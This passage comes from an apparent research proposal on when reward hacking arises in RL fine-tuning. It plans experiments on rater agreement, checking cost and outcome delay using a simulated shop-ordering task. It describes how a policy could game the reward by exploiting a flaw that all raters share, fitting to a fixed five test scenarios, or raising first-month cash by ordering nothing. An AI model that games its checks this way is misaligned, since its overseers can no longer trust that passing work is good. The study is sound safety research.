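The second experiment needs a task with an exact check that researchers can keep out of training. It could reuse much of Egashira and colleagues' design. They chose a difficulty that left both models plenty of room to improve. But their sums have no early outcome that could stand in for a later one, so the experiment needs another task to vary delay.

The policy could write short programs that decide how much stock a simulated shop orders each day. A simulator would run each program for a simulated year in each of 100 scenarios with different customer demand. The exact check would accept a program if the shop reached a target profit in every scenario.

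**Agreement.** Three simulated raters would know the exact verdict but wrongly accept 15% of failing programs, and the majority verdict would be the reward. Only the pattern of their errors would differ:

| Raters' errors | Agreement between two raters on failing programs | Failing programs accepted by the majority at first |
|---|---|---|
| Random and independent | 74.5% | 6.1% |
| Random and identical | 100% | 15% |
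| Each rater accepts a different feature, and the features never occur together at first | 70% | 0% |
| All raters accept the same feature | 100% | 15% |

If low agreement causes hacking, the conditions with 70% and 74.5% agreement should have the largest losses. If exploitable errors cause it, the largest loss should occur when all the raters accept the same feature, even though they agree perfectly. The condition with identical random errors is a control because it has the same agreement and initial error rate as the shared-feature condition, but no feature for the policy to exploit.

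To test checking cost, one copy of the model would earn its reward from all 100 scenarios, a second from the same five every time, and a third from five drawn at random each time. The two partial checks cost the same, so they should lead to equal losses if cost itself matters. If coverage matters, only the fixed five should produce programs that fail in the other scenarios. About 32% of the time, the random check would still accept a program that fails in 20 of the 100 scenarios, but the policy could not prepare for particular scenarios.

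Zhang used a similar design, changing only the tests that supplied the reward. But on 313 of the 378 tasks in the benchmark, the original and extra sets shared no tests, so the comparison changed which tests ran as well as how many. Taking the five scenarios from the full set of 100 avoids this problem.

To test outcome delay, one copy of the program would train on an early substitute, the shop's cash after one month. The program can raise this figure by ordering nothing and selling the initial stock, which leaves the shelves empty for the rest of the year. A second copy would train on the full-year result, with each reward arriving 20 updates late. If waiting causes hacking, this copy should lose gold reward. If the substitute causes it, this copy should learn more slowly, or perhaps unstably, but have no false target to exploit. A third copy would train on first-month cash plus the value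 of the remaining stock. This reward is available as early as the first copy's, so if the third copy loses less gold reward than the first, that would show that the quality of the substitute matters.

Each condition needs about ten runs with different seeds. If five of ten runs collapse in one condition and none in another, the difference is just significant (p = 0.03), but four against none would not be. The experiment would show whether changing a measure can cause damage on this task, but not how often real tasks have such errors, because the researchers chose the errors themselves.

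### Confounds in the comparison across tasks

On real tasks, rater agreement, checking cost and outcome delay probably vary together. If the other two measures explain half of the variation in delay, estimating delay's separate effect takes about twice as many tasks as it would if the measures were unrelated. If they explain 80%, it takes about five times as many. Researchers should therefore look for tasks that combine the measures in unusual ways. For example, weather forecasts are easy to check but require a wait, while auditing a long report takes a lot of work but requires no wait. People can rate a joke immediately and still disagree about it.

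A model's starting ability could also explain any correlation. A model that already succeeds 95% of the time has little room to improve, and one that never succeeds gets no useful training signal. Rafailov and colleagues found a similar problem when they compared the accuracy of policies' implicit reward models with the policies' performance. One of their three training methods showed a weak positive relationship, but only because larger models did better on both measures. The relationship disappeared among models of the same size. Researchers should choose prompts that give similar starting success rates across tasks and control statistically for any remaining differences.

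A prediction must also work on kinds of task that were not used to fit it. If some programming tasks are used to fit the prediction and others to test it, the prediction may only capture how this model behaves on programming. Researchers should put all programming tasks in the same group and test each group with a prediction fitted to the others. They should separate prompts and training runs in the same way. Wen, Lou and colleagues formed 90 pairs from ten reward models by using each in turn as the gold reward. Those pairs are useful for comparing measures, but they are not 90 independent cases.

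Choosing only tasks with an affordable gold reward biases the sample, because it excludes many of the tasks that are hardest to check. Questions about past events, whose outcomes are already known, can replace some of the excluded tasks with long delays. When checks are expensive, researchers may have to use fewer prompts per task and accept less certain results.

### When an index would be useful

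An index is useful only if it improves on predictions that a developer can already make. A simple baseline could use the starting success rate, answer length and the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons. A stronger baseline would add an audit of the proxy. An index passes the test if adding it to the baseline improves the predicted ranking on groups of tasks that were not used for fitting.

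Suppose a developer has 100 tasks, 20 of which will degrade badly, and can run extra checks on only 20. Choosing at random would find four of the bad tasks on average. If the baseline finds ten and adding rater agreement raises this to 11, the improvement could easily be chance. If adding rater agreement raises it to 15, and a repeat with new tasks gives a similar gain, then using it would change which tasks get extra checks and prevent real damage.

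The more expensive an index is to measure, the more it should have to improve prediction. A developer can often estimate checking cost and resolution delay in a few minutes, so even a small improvement could justify using them. Rater agreement is more expensive. Having two experts each judge 200 professional outputs at $86 per review would cost $34,400. The developer could instead use those 400 reviews on the outputs that score highest under the proxy, which might reveal the exploit itself. Rater agreement should therefore have to predict degradation better than those reviews do.
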